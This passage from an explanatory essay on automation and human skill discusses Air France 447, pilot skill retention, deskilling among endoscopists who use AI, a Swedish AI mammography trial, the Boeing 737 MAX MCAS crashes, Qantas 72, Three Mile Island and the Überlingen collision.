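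The displays gave the pilots little help. The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the screen showed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, and a maximum speed without a minimum. This may have encouraged the junior co-pilot's apparent fear of flying too fast. Shaking may have added to that fear, because the pilots' training had linked it to excessive speed as well, although on this aircraft it meant that a stall was near. An alarm for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began. No instrument showed the angle at which the wings met the air, and at night the senior co-pilot could not easily see how the junior one was moving the control stick.

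The flight director's guidance bars disappeared and came back several times. While the stall warning was sounding, they showed a nose-up command. The BEA thought the bars had probably influenced the junior co-pilot. If so, following them was a commission error. He may also have shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. That belief was true while all the computers' protections were working, much as the Asiana trainee's belief about the autothrottle was true in most modes.

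All three pilots had practised losing their speed readings in a simulator during the previous year. That exercise did not include the many messages they saw over the Atlantic, and they did not connect the real failure with the exercise. The BEA's final list of causes includes the lack of high-altitude training, the poor display of the fault, and the effects of surprise. The BEA has strong evidence that the pilots were unprepared but much less evidence that they had once been better, because showing that would require earlier measurements of the same pilots doing the same task.

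### Hands remember better than heads

A simulator experiment shows more precisely which skills fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each flew for about five hours in total, with different amounts of automation, alongside a second pilot who carried out orders but offered no advice.

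Casner and colleagues were following up a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who had trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without practice. The trainees could still scan the instruments and move the controls well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. Casner's team wanted to know whether the same thing happens to pilots who fly regularly but leave most of the work to computers.

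Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off, yet the group still flew well by hand. On the way down to the airport, they strayed from their assigned altitude on five of 48 occasions without these aids and on one of 48 with the autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest decline, and the researchers described the pilots as somewhat rusty.

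Speed control was worst when pilots shared the work with the machine. After abandoning a landing, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets when they steered by hand with the autothrottle and flight director on, but only 2 of 32 when they controlled everything themselves. Casner and colleagues thought the fast pace of this phase had probably overwhelmed the pilots' skills. Pilots also missed speeds and altitudes on the way down to the airport, and there the researchers suspected a different problem, that pilots had trouble using the autothrottle without the autopilot.

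Pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which stores the route and follows it. All of them had learned to navigate by radio beacons, but none still practised. Nearly all could tune a beacon and fly to it, but they made errors later, when they had to consult the chart and work out what to do next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the minimum safe height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

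The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally announce the fault.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Went off course or near a stall | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All speed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

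The speed fault resembles the one on flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots trusted the false reading until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, unlike the Air France co-pilot, but only five added thrust. Half triggered no more than two warnings, and the other half triggered four to 13 before they solved the problem.

About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20 percent of the time when automation was flying, and 7 percent of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This may mean, as the researchers suggested, that following along while a computer navigates preserves the skill. It could also mean that some pilots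 were less attentive that day. The experiment tested each pilot only once, so it cannot show how good any of them used to be.

### Rules for practising by hand

Pilots have long had to fly regularly to keep their privileges. Under the US rules that Casner and colleagues describe, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in clear weather, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months. The instrument limit is shorter because thinking skills have been found to fade faster than manual ones. These limits were meant for people who stop flying, and they do little to maintain the skills of pilots who fly every week on autopilot.

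After flight 447, the BEA asked the European regulator to make regular practice in handling an approaching stall compulsory, including at high altitude, and to add surprise to training. European rules have called for training in preventing and recovering from loss of control since 2016. Since March 2019, section 121.423 of the US aviation regulations has required airline pilots to practice in a simulator, where they must fly by hand at low speed and without reliable speed readings, and recover from a full stall. The section does not set a minimum amount of hand flying on passenger flights.

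Simulator practice works less well if pilots know what is coming. In the 2014 experiment, pilots who said their airline trained them to deal with puzzling instruments handled the three faults no better than those who said it did not. Casner and colleagues thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. They recommended more flying without the flight director, because pilots who follow its bars don't practice reading the instruments. For navigation and diagnosis, they suggested frequent practice, perhaps on an ordinary computer, or closer monitoring of the automation.

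The safety consultant Mohan Ranganathan said in October that pilots are gradually losing their manual flying skills (The New Indian Express, *'Automation is eroding pilots' manual flying skills'*, 2026). This is one expert's opinion, and the experiment suggests that the larger problem may be pilots' ability to work out where they are and what has failed.

### The Paris verdict

French courts have spent years deciding whether Air France and Airbus committed a crime by leaving pilots unprepared. A Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter in 2023. It found carelessness but no certain causal link to the crash, according to Estado de Minas' *Decisão judicial sobre acidente aéreo Rio-Paris será emitida em maio* (2025). Prosecutors had asked for that acquittal but sought convictions at the appeal trial in late 2025.

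On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies and fined each 225,000 euros, the maximum. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the judges held them "solely and entirely responsible". They found that Airbus had underestimated the problem with the probes and had not properly informed airlines' crews, and that Air France had failed to train its pilots for the problem or inform them adequately. Air France had begun replacing this type of probe, and finished work on the first aircraft two days before the crash.

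The presiding judge said of the pilots that "nothing can be held against them". This goes further than the BEA, which does not assign blame in its investigations but listed the pilots' inappropriate control movements among the events that led to the crash. The court described an "extremely complex failure", while the BEA wrote that the crew probably never understood they had a "simple" loss of speed readings. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the fault was simple but the pilots saw a long list of its effects.

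In the Air France 447 case, the court convicted the companies that had prepared the pilots, whereas in Tempe only the operator faced charges. The conviction may not be final, because both companies said they would appeal, according to Associated Press' *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026).

### Endoscopists before and after AI

A similar question now applies to doctors. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well doctors who had become used to this help performed without it.

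Four Polish clinics had introduced the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial in which it was on some days and off on others. The researchers later compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each clinic to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the tool. The comparison covered 1,443 patients and 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

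Before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, working without it, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. Detection fell at all four clinics, and adjusting for the patients' age and sex did not remove the difference. Healthcare in Europe (2025) quoted a comment calling the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

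### Other explanations for the drop

The study was observational and did not assign some doctors to use AI and others to go without, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel, and for more than a third of the patients, they did not know the reason for the procedure.

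Results from the days with AI make this explanation more plausible. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients examined with AI, more than without it in the same months but less than before it arrived. In 20 earlier randomized trials, AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points on average. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had looked just as carefully, detection with AI should have been above the earlier rate of 28.4 percent. A change in the patients would have lowered detection both with and without AI, but so would doctors becoming less careful in general.

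Budzyń and colleagues also suggested that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. In their own study, comparing only the days with AI and the days without it would show a gain of about three points, even though both results were lower than before AI was introduced.

Part of the fall may also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest drop, about 12 points. Doctors still found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, at a rate of about six per 100 colonoscopies. They found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm, but they do not show that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

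Even if AI did cause the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. These doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience, and it would be odd for them to forget how to recognize an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argued against ordinary drift as the explanation because such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much in so short a time, but the same reasoning counts against rapid skill loss. They proposed that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and cited an experiment in which doctors using the tool moved their eyes less. If so, the doctors had developed a habit of looking less carefully, which is closer to complacency and might be faster to correct than a lost skill.

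By contrast, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treated a study by Okumura and colleagues of colonoscopy with AI as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from the tool over time. Budzyń and colleagues called for randomized crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. Tracking clinics without AI over the same months would also help separate the effect of AI from changes in the patients.

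### Better with the machine, worse without it

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported the full results of a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening in The Lancet. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two radiologists without it. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

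The Swedish trial is stronger evidence than the Polish study, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of women differed in some important way. But the trial measured how many cancers radiologists find while using AI, whereas the Polish study measured how many adenomas doctors find once the AI is off. AI can help doctors find more while they use it and still make them worse at finding adenomas without it.

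Whether patients benefit overall depends partly on how often the AI is available. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic's doctors find adenomas in 28 percent of patients before they have AI. After they get used to it, they find adenomas in 33 percent of patients with the AI on and 22 percent with it off. If the AI is available nine days out of ten, the clinic's average rises to about 32 percent. If it is available only half the time, the average falls to 27.5 percent, slightly lower than before the clinic had AI.

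The Swedish result also does not show that radiologists are immune to the problem. Budzyń and colleagues cited an earlier mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected computer support. If the radiologists in the Swedish trial read mammograms for both groups, and grew less careful with those without AI support, the comparison would make AI look somewhat better than it is. A hospital could check whether its doctors' unaided detection is declining by recording each doctor's detection rate before it introduces AI, then switching the AI off for a small random sample of patients and having a second doctor review those cases.

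## Pilots fighting the software: the Boeing 737 MAX

Software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull it up. The pilots were right, unlike the co-pilot of Air France 447, who kept pulling the nose up when he needed to lower it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both crews could switch the software off, but Boeing had not told the Lion Air crew that the software existed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched it off but then could not undo its changes by hand.

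### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX is an update of an older 737, with larger engines in redesigned housings. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing found that when the wings met the air at a steep angle, the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up further. The company adjusted the aircraft's shape and added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds.

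MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise or lower the nose with the control column, which moves hinged panels, called elevators, on the back of the stabilizer. To avoid holding the column in place, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabilizer. They usually do this with switches on the control wheel that run an electric motor, but they can also turn a trim wheel by hand.

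MCAS acted only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle. It then trimmed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with their trim switches, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they let go, MCAS trimmed again. The aircraft had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, so a single sensor stuck at a high reading could trigger it repeatedly.

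### Lion Air 610

Throughout the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. As the nose lifted for take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall, and the captain's speed and altitude readings were lower than the first officer's. The first officer asked a controller what altitude and speed the radar showed.

When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS activated again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they retracted the flaps again, MCAS trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots trimmed back up each time, but at the end they did not fully offset MCAS, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea.

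A crew who knew about MCAS could have left the flaps out. *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, traced the loss of control to a faulty sensor that was the only source of data for an "undisclosed" system. Euronews (2019) reported that the investigators also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft safely with the same fault on its previous flight. After MCAS had acted several times, they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used two cut-out switches to disconnect the trim motor, then reconnected it to see what would happen. The problem returned almost at once, so the captain disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. This worked, although they didn't know what system they were overriding. But their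 defect report was incomplete, and nobody fixed the fault before the next crew took off. Antonia Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, reports that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, and that Boeing was the catalyst but not the sole cause.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

Within ten days of the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA warned airlines that a faulty sensor could make the aircraft repeatedly trim its nose down. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* quotes Boeing's bulletin, which attributed this to "the pitch trim system" and told pilots to use the cut-out switches. Ethiopian Airlines had added the bulletin to its manual.

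The captain of flight 302 was 29 and had 8,122 flight hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. According to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees just after take-off, while the right one read about 15. The captain's column began to shake, and the left-hand speed and altitude displays read too low.

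The captain engaged the autopilot on his third try, which kept MCAS off for about half a minute. But the autopilot was using the same bad data, which made the aircraft appear too slow, so it lowered the nose to gain speed and then disconnected. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated.

The table follows the bureau's timeline, except for the lowest stabilizer position before the cut-out, which comes from SKYbrary. At lower numbers, the stabilizer pushes the nose down harder.

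| Seconds after MCAS first acted | What happened | Stabilizer position (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | First MCAS command, lasting 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 14 | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
| 22 | Second MCAS command, which the captain interrupts | Down to 0.4 |
| 28 | Captain trims up for 9 seconds | Back to 2.3 |
| 38 | Crew disconnect the trim motor | 2.3 |
| 43 | Third MCAS command, with no effect | 2.3 |
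| 109 | First officer tries the trim wheel by hand | About the same |
| 191 | Motor connected again; two brief inputs to trim up | 2.3 |
| 201 | Fourth MCAS command, lasting 5 seconds | Down to 1.0 |
| 224 | Recording ends | |

For two and a half minutes with the motor disconnected, the pilots pulled on their columns with an average force of 94 pounds. The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. Even so, they climbed from 1,500 feet above the airfield to 6,200. The captain then said the pitch was "not enough" and told the first officer to "put them up". The recorder picked up a click like that of the cut-out switches. They tried the autopilot again without success, and MCAS acted ten seconds later. The nose went from just above level to almost eight degrees below in 3.5 seconds. By the end of the recording, the aircraft was diving at 500 knots.

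### Why the trim wheel would not turn

When the crew disconnected the motor, the stabilizer was still about 2.5 units from where it needed to be for level flight. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that correcting this by hand would have taken 40 turns of the wheel. But the air was pressing hard on the tail, and the wheel gets harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster or moves further out of trim. The first officer said within seconds that the manual trim was not working.

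Levin reports in *Ethiopia Says Boeing Pilot Training for Max Jet Was Inadequate* that pilots who re-created the flight in a simulator could not turn the wheels either. On a pilots' forum, Magnis (2020) reproduced in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737* the results of further tests on a rig that measured the force needed. The wheel took about 9 pounds of force on the ground and 21 pounds at 340 knots with the aircraft in trim. At the same speed but 1.5 units out of trim, it took 30 to 40 pounds, and nobody could turn it with one hand. The real flight was 2.5 units out of trim, which the rig could not simulate.

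The crew left the engines near take-off power, and the rising speed made the wheel even harder to turn. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots when they disconnected the motor, and it later went above 360, past the 340-knot limit. An overspeed warning sounded, and both pilots remarked on the speed, but neither reduced power. The automatic throttle would normally have done so after take-off, but the computers had stopped sending it valid commands because the left and right speed readings disagreed. The crew got no alert about this. The captain's column was also still shaking to warn that the aircraft was too slow.

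The electric motor could have corrected the trim much more easily than the manual wheel. In the nine seconds the captain held the switch, the stabilizer moved from 0.4 to 2.3 units, or about 0.2 units a second. At that rate, roughly 12 more seconds would have removed the remaining 2.5 units, and the crew could then have disconnected the motor with little force left on the column. Even if the wheel had moved freely, turning it 40 times at one turn a second would have taken 40 seconds.

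### Full and partial lock-out

The MAX pilots were only partly locked out, whereas the technicians in *Westworld* had no working control. The pilots still had the trim switches, the cut-out switches, the trim wheel and the flaps, and any of these could help under the right conditions.

Nobody had told the Lion Air crew about MCAS, so they had no reason to connect its behavior with the flaps. The Ethiopian crew had read or been given a warning and used the cut-out switches it recommended. But those switches disconnected the pilots' electric trim as well as the automatic trim, so the crew needed to use the motor to undo the nose-down trim before disconnecting it. Boeing's bulletin did say that pilots had to counteract the nose-down trim "completely", but it is easy to see why a crew struggling to hold the nose up would reach for the switches first. After that, they could trim the aircraft only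 with the trim wheel, which was too hard to turn.

Pulling on the column, the most natural response, didn't stop MCAS, even though the Ethiopian crew pulled six times as hard as it took to release the autopilot's altitude hold on Eastern 401. That took a push of about 15 pounds, which may have been accidental. A safe override therefore needs a force or action that people won't produce by accident but will readily use in an emergency.

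### How quickly Boeing expected pilots to react

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it shouldn't, and rated this a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognize the problem and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the column by trimming. If the nose-down trim continued, Boeing assumed they would treat it as a runaway stabilizer, which already had a procedure that included the cut-out switches. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make these assumptions.

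On flight 302, the captain first trimmed the nose up 14 seconds after MCAS began to act. By then, MCAS had moved the stabilizer 2.5 units. The crew used the cut-out switches after 38 seconds, which is fairly quick for pilots who have to work out what is wrong, but not immediate. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a continuous runaway, but MCAS stopped after several seconds and then started again.

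Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face a shaking control column or warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect the crew's response. It compared the crashes with Air France 447, whose pilots had also faced a long list of messages. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the assumptions behind the MAX's certification did not match how real crews had responded.

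Endsley, whose experiments had shown how slowly people recover after automatic control, told Congress that an international panel of regulators had also criticized the neglect of human factors. The criticism applies both to Boeing's assumption and to how the company tested it. A simulator trial that began with a false sensor reading would have shown whether ordinary pilots could find the right procedure while the column shook and alarms sounded.

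### The dispute over the crew

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's final report gave one probable cause, the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, which it described as unrecoverable. According to SKYbrary's summary, the report's ten contributing factors all concern Boeing's design, its safety analysis, or the training and information it provided. One was that Boeing had not answered safety questions from Ethiopian Airlines.

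The NTSB agreed that MCAS had started the emergency but thought the crew could have recovered by using the procedures they had. It wanted Ethiopia's report to add the crew's inadequate use of electric trim and failure to manage engine power as causes. It also said the airline had not prepared its pilots to follow the warnings issued after the Lion Air crash. Ethiopia did not include these comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the "unusual step" of publishing them itself.

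The BEA, which had investigated Air France 447, also criticized the crew's actions before MCAS first acted. It said they should have followed the procedures for a stall warning and unreliable speed, and it faulted the captain for repeatedly trying to engage the autopilot. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played a greater role than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* quotes John Lauber, a former NTSB member, who said investigators should have looked more closely at why the crew "failed to take meaningful action".

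The flight data support much of this criticism. The crew left the power high, and they stopped trimming up while the aircraft was still far out of trim. When they reconnected the motor near the end, they had ten seconds before MCAS acted again. That was enough time to regain about two units of trim, but they made only two brief inputs. The FAA had also told pilots to leave the motor disconnected for the rest of the flight.

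But the data do not show that these were unusually poor pilots. The captain's last simulator check was rated "very good", and the computer-based course that prepared 737 pilots for the MAX did not mention MCAS. Of the three crews who faced this fault, only one disconnected the motor in time and kept control. A better-prepared crew might have saved flight 302, but an aircraft that needs an unusually good crew to survive the failure of one sensor is still badly designed. Ethiopia's report could have included both points, and airlines would have learned more from it.

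The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The NTSB thought a bird or some other object had struck it, while Ethiopia's investigators pointed to earlier electrical faults on the aircraft. The cause matters for preventing sensor failures, but MCAS would have responded to the false reading the same way in either case.

### Qantas 72

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when its flight computers suddenly lowered the nose. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the problem to one of three units that supply data such as speed and altitude. The unit was probably labelling one kind of data as another, as if it had reported an altitude as an angle.

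The flight computers had some protection against this. They compared all three units' measurements of the angle between the wings and the air, and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two suddenly differed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But if the faulty unit produced another false spike 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers could use the false reading. When this happened, the reading indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down.

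The captain pulled back on the control stick, but at first this seemed to have no effect. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. The aircraft then responded, and the crew returned it to 37,000 feet after a loss of 650 feet. A second, gentler dive came less than three minutes after the first. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed safely. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, most of them because the first dive threw people who weren't wearing seat belts against the ceiling.

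Better pilots could have done little to prevent those injuries, since the dive was over almost as soon as the crew could react. The ATSB called the crew's response timely and appropriate. It also thought the fault was very unlikely to cause anything worse, and found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. Airbus redesigned how the computers handle these readings.

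### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing have handled dangerous pilot commands differently. On an Airbus such as the A330, the flight computers normally enforce hard limits. Even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back, the computers keep the wings below the angle at which they stall. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who uses more force can go past it.

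Hard limits protect a frightened or confused pilot. Air France 447 stalled only after its computers had dropped this protection. They also let a pilot avoiding another aircraft pull as hard as possible without having to judge how much is safe. But computers with bad data may enforce a limit when the aircraft is nowhere near it, and on Qantas 72 the pilot could not immediately overrule them.

Soft limits let a pilot who knows the computer is wrong override it. But a mistaken pilot can override it just as easily, and some accidents have happened because people overruled a machine that was right. The force needed to override the computer must also be low enough to sustain, since a force that a pilot can hold for five seconds may be too much for two and a half minutes.

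MCAS was meant to change how the aircraft handled, not to impose either kind of limit, and it could repeatedly move the stabilizer without any pilot input. Boeing gave pilots the final say in principle, as with its soft limits, but they could not override MCAS by pulling harder on the control column.

The two aircraft also needed sensor data for different purposes. The A330's flight computers depend on it, so Airbus fitted three sources, which lets the computers outvote one that is wrong. With two sources, a computer can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. Two sources would have been enough for MCAS because pilots can fly the MAX without it, so it could have switched itself off when they disagreed.

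### Changes to MCAS and to certification

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019. Later that year, Boeing announced that MCAS would act only if both sensors agreed, and only once in response to a false reading. Boeing also limited how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, so that pilots could always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes address the faults in both crashes, and a crew can now keep the nose up without first identifying MCAS or finding the right switch.

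A technical board that advised the FAA reviewed the new design. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board accepted Boeing's revised safety assessment of August 2020 and made Boeing explain an error in its analysis of a runaway stabilizer at low altitude. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with simulator training for its pilots, and airlines still use it with the revised MCAS. Ethiopia's report of December 2022 recommended that Boeing make MCAS compare both sensors, which Boeing had already done.

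Changing how regulators judge pilots' reactions is a larger task, because the designs of other aircraft may rely on the same assumptions. In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. If the manufacturer of any airliner certified in the United States assumed that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, the NTSB wanted it to consider every alert the crew might face at once. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, and to require systems that tell pilots what to do first when several alarms sound together.

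In December 2020 Congress passed an aircraft certification law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can operate the flight controls without a pilot's command. Two years later it ordered further changes to the MAX, including an additional, calculated reading of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings. Congress gave Boeing and the airlines three years from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10, the largest version, to make these changes to aircraft already in service.

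## When the machine was right: Three Mile Island and Überlingen

Giving people more control does not always make a system safer, although the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX did need more power to overrule their aircraft. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back the emergency cooling that was protecting a nuclear reactor. Over the German town of Überlingen in 2002, an airline crew descended despite their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb, and they hit another aircraft.

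### Three Mile Island

Just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds, according to TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, which reprints part of the official account. The reactor shut down a few seconds later, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat afterward and still needs cooling water.

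Pressure in the reactor's cooling system had risen, and a relief valve opened to lower it. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators thought this meant the valve had shut. It meant only that the control system had stopped sending the signal to open the valve.

About two minutes into the accident, pumps automatically began forcing emergency cooling water into the system. Within a few minutes, the operators stopped one pump and sharply reduced the flow from the other. They were watching the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure. They had been trained never to let this tank fill up, and the level was rising, so they thought the system had too much water. In fact, the reactor was running short of water, while water and steam moved up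 toward the open valve at the top of the tank.

Water escaped through the open valve for more than two hours, until somebody closed another valve in the same line. Without enough water, the fuel overheated, and inspections years later showed that about half of the core had melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, agreed with other investigators that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. But it did not think that "operator error" explained much. The operators overrode pumps that were working correctly because they trusted a light and a level gauge, not because they distrusted machines in general.

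### Why the operators cut the cooling

The commission found that the operators' training had not prepared them for a serious accident, and that the plant's procedures, on one reading, called for what they did. The control room displayed the cooling water's pressure and temperature, but nothing showed directly that the water was turning into steam at that combination. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

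The plant's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, had known about the danger. In a similar accident at another plant, operators had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, one of the company's senior engineers warned that this could be very serious in other circumstances and urged the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed.

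Bainbridge criticized designers who regard operators as unreliable. The commission found the opposite attitude at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency responsible for reactor safety. Roger Mattson, an NRC director, described a "mindset" that "the operator was a force for good". Safety studies could therefore leave operators out and still seem cautious, because operators were expected only to improve matters. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, wrote separately that the operators' ability to defeat the safety system had not received enough attention.

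Regulators and companies had also concentrated on the largest accidents, such as a break in a huge pipe, which happen too fast for people to respond and have to be handled automatically. They had studied smaller leaks much less, though these develop slowly and the outcome can depend on operators taking the right action. The extra time helps only if operators can work out what is happening, and at Three Mile Island they misunderstood it and made the accident worse.

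The building around the reactor contained most of the radioactive material. One projection gave an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the roughly two million people living within 50 miles, which means about a 50 percent chance of none, 35 percent of one and 12 percent of two. About 325,000 of those people would eventually die of cancer from other causes, so nobody could detect the extra deaths. The commission thought the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress, and put the financial cost at $1 billion to $2 billion or more.

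### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Italy to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, and their paths crossed at right angles near Lake Constance. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

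Both aircraft had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. It uses radio signals from nearby aircraft to calculate whether any is coming too close. It first gives a "traffic" warning, then, if the danger continues, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. The two aircraft's systems coordinate, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". The pilots then fly the maneuver by hand.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
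|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts ordering a descent to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | Crew begin to descend; TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend", and the crew soon do |
| 33 | Co-pilot points out the advice to climb | |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order | |
| 22 | | TCAS says "increase descent" |
| 13 | | Crew tell the controller about their TCAS descent |
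| 8 | TCAS says "increase climb" | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The Boeing's crew had followed TCAS correctly, but the Tupolev's descent put both aircraft at the same height. A rough calculation suggests that if the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed about 700 feet below it. Climbing would have widened the gap.

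TCAS could not adjust after the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what it advised. The version on both aircraft could reverse its instructions only under certain conditions, one of which was a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The aircraft were descending at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other in height, so each crew kept getting the original advice.

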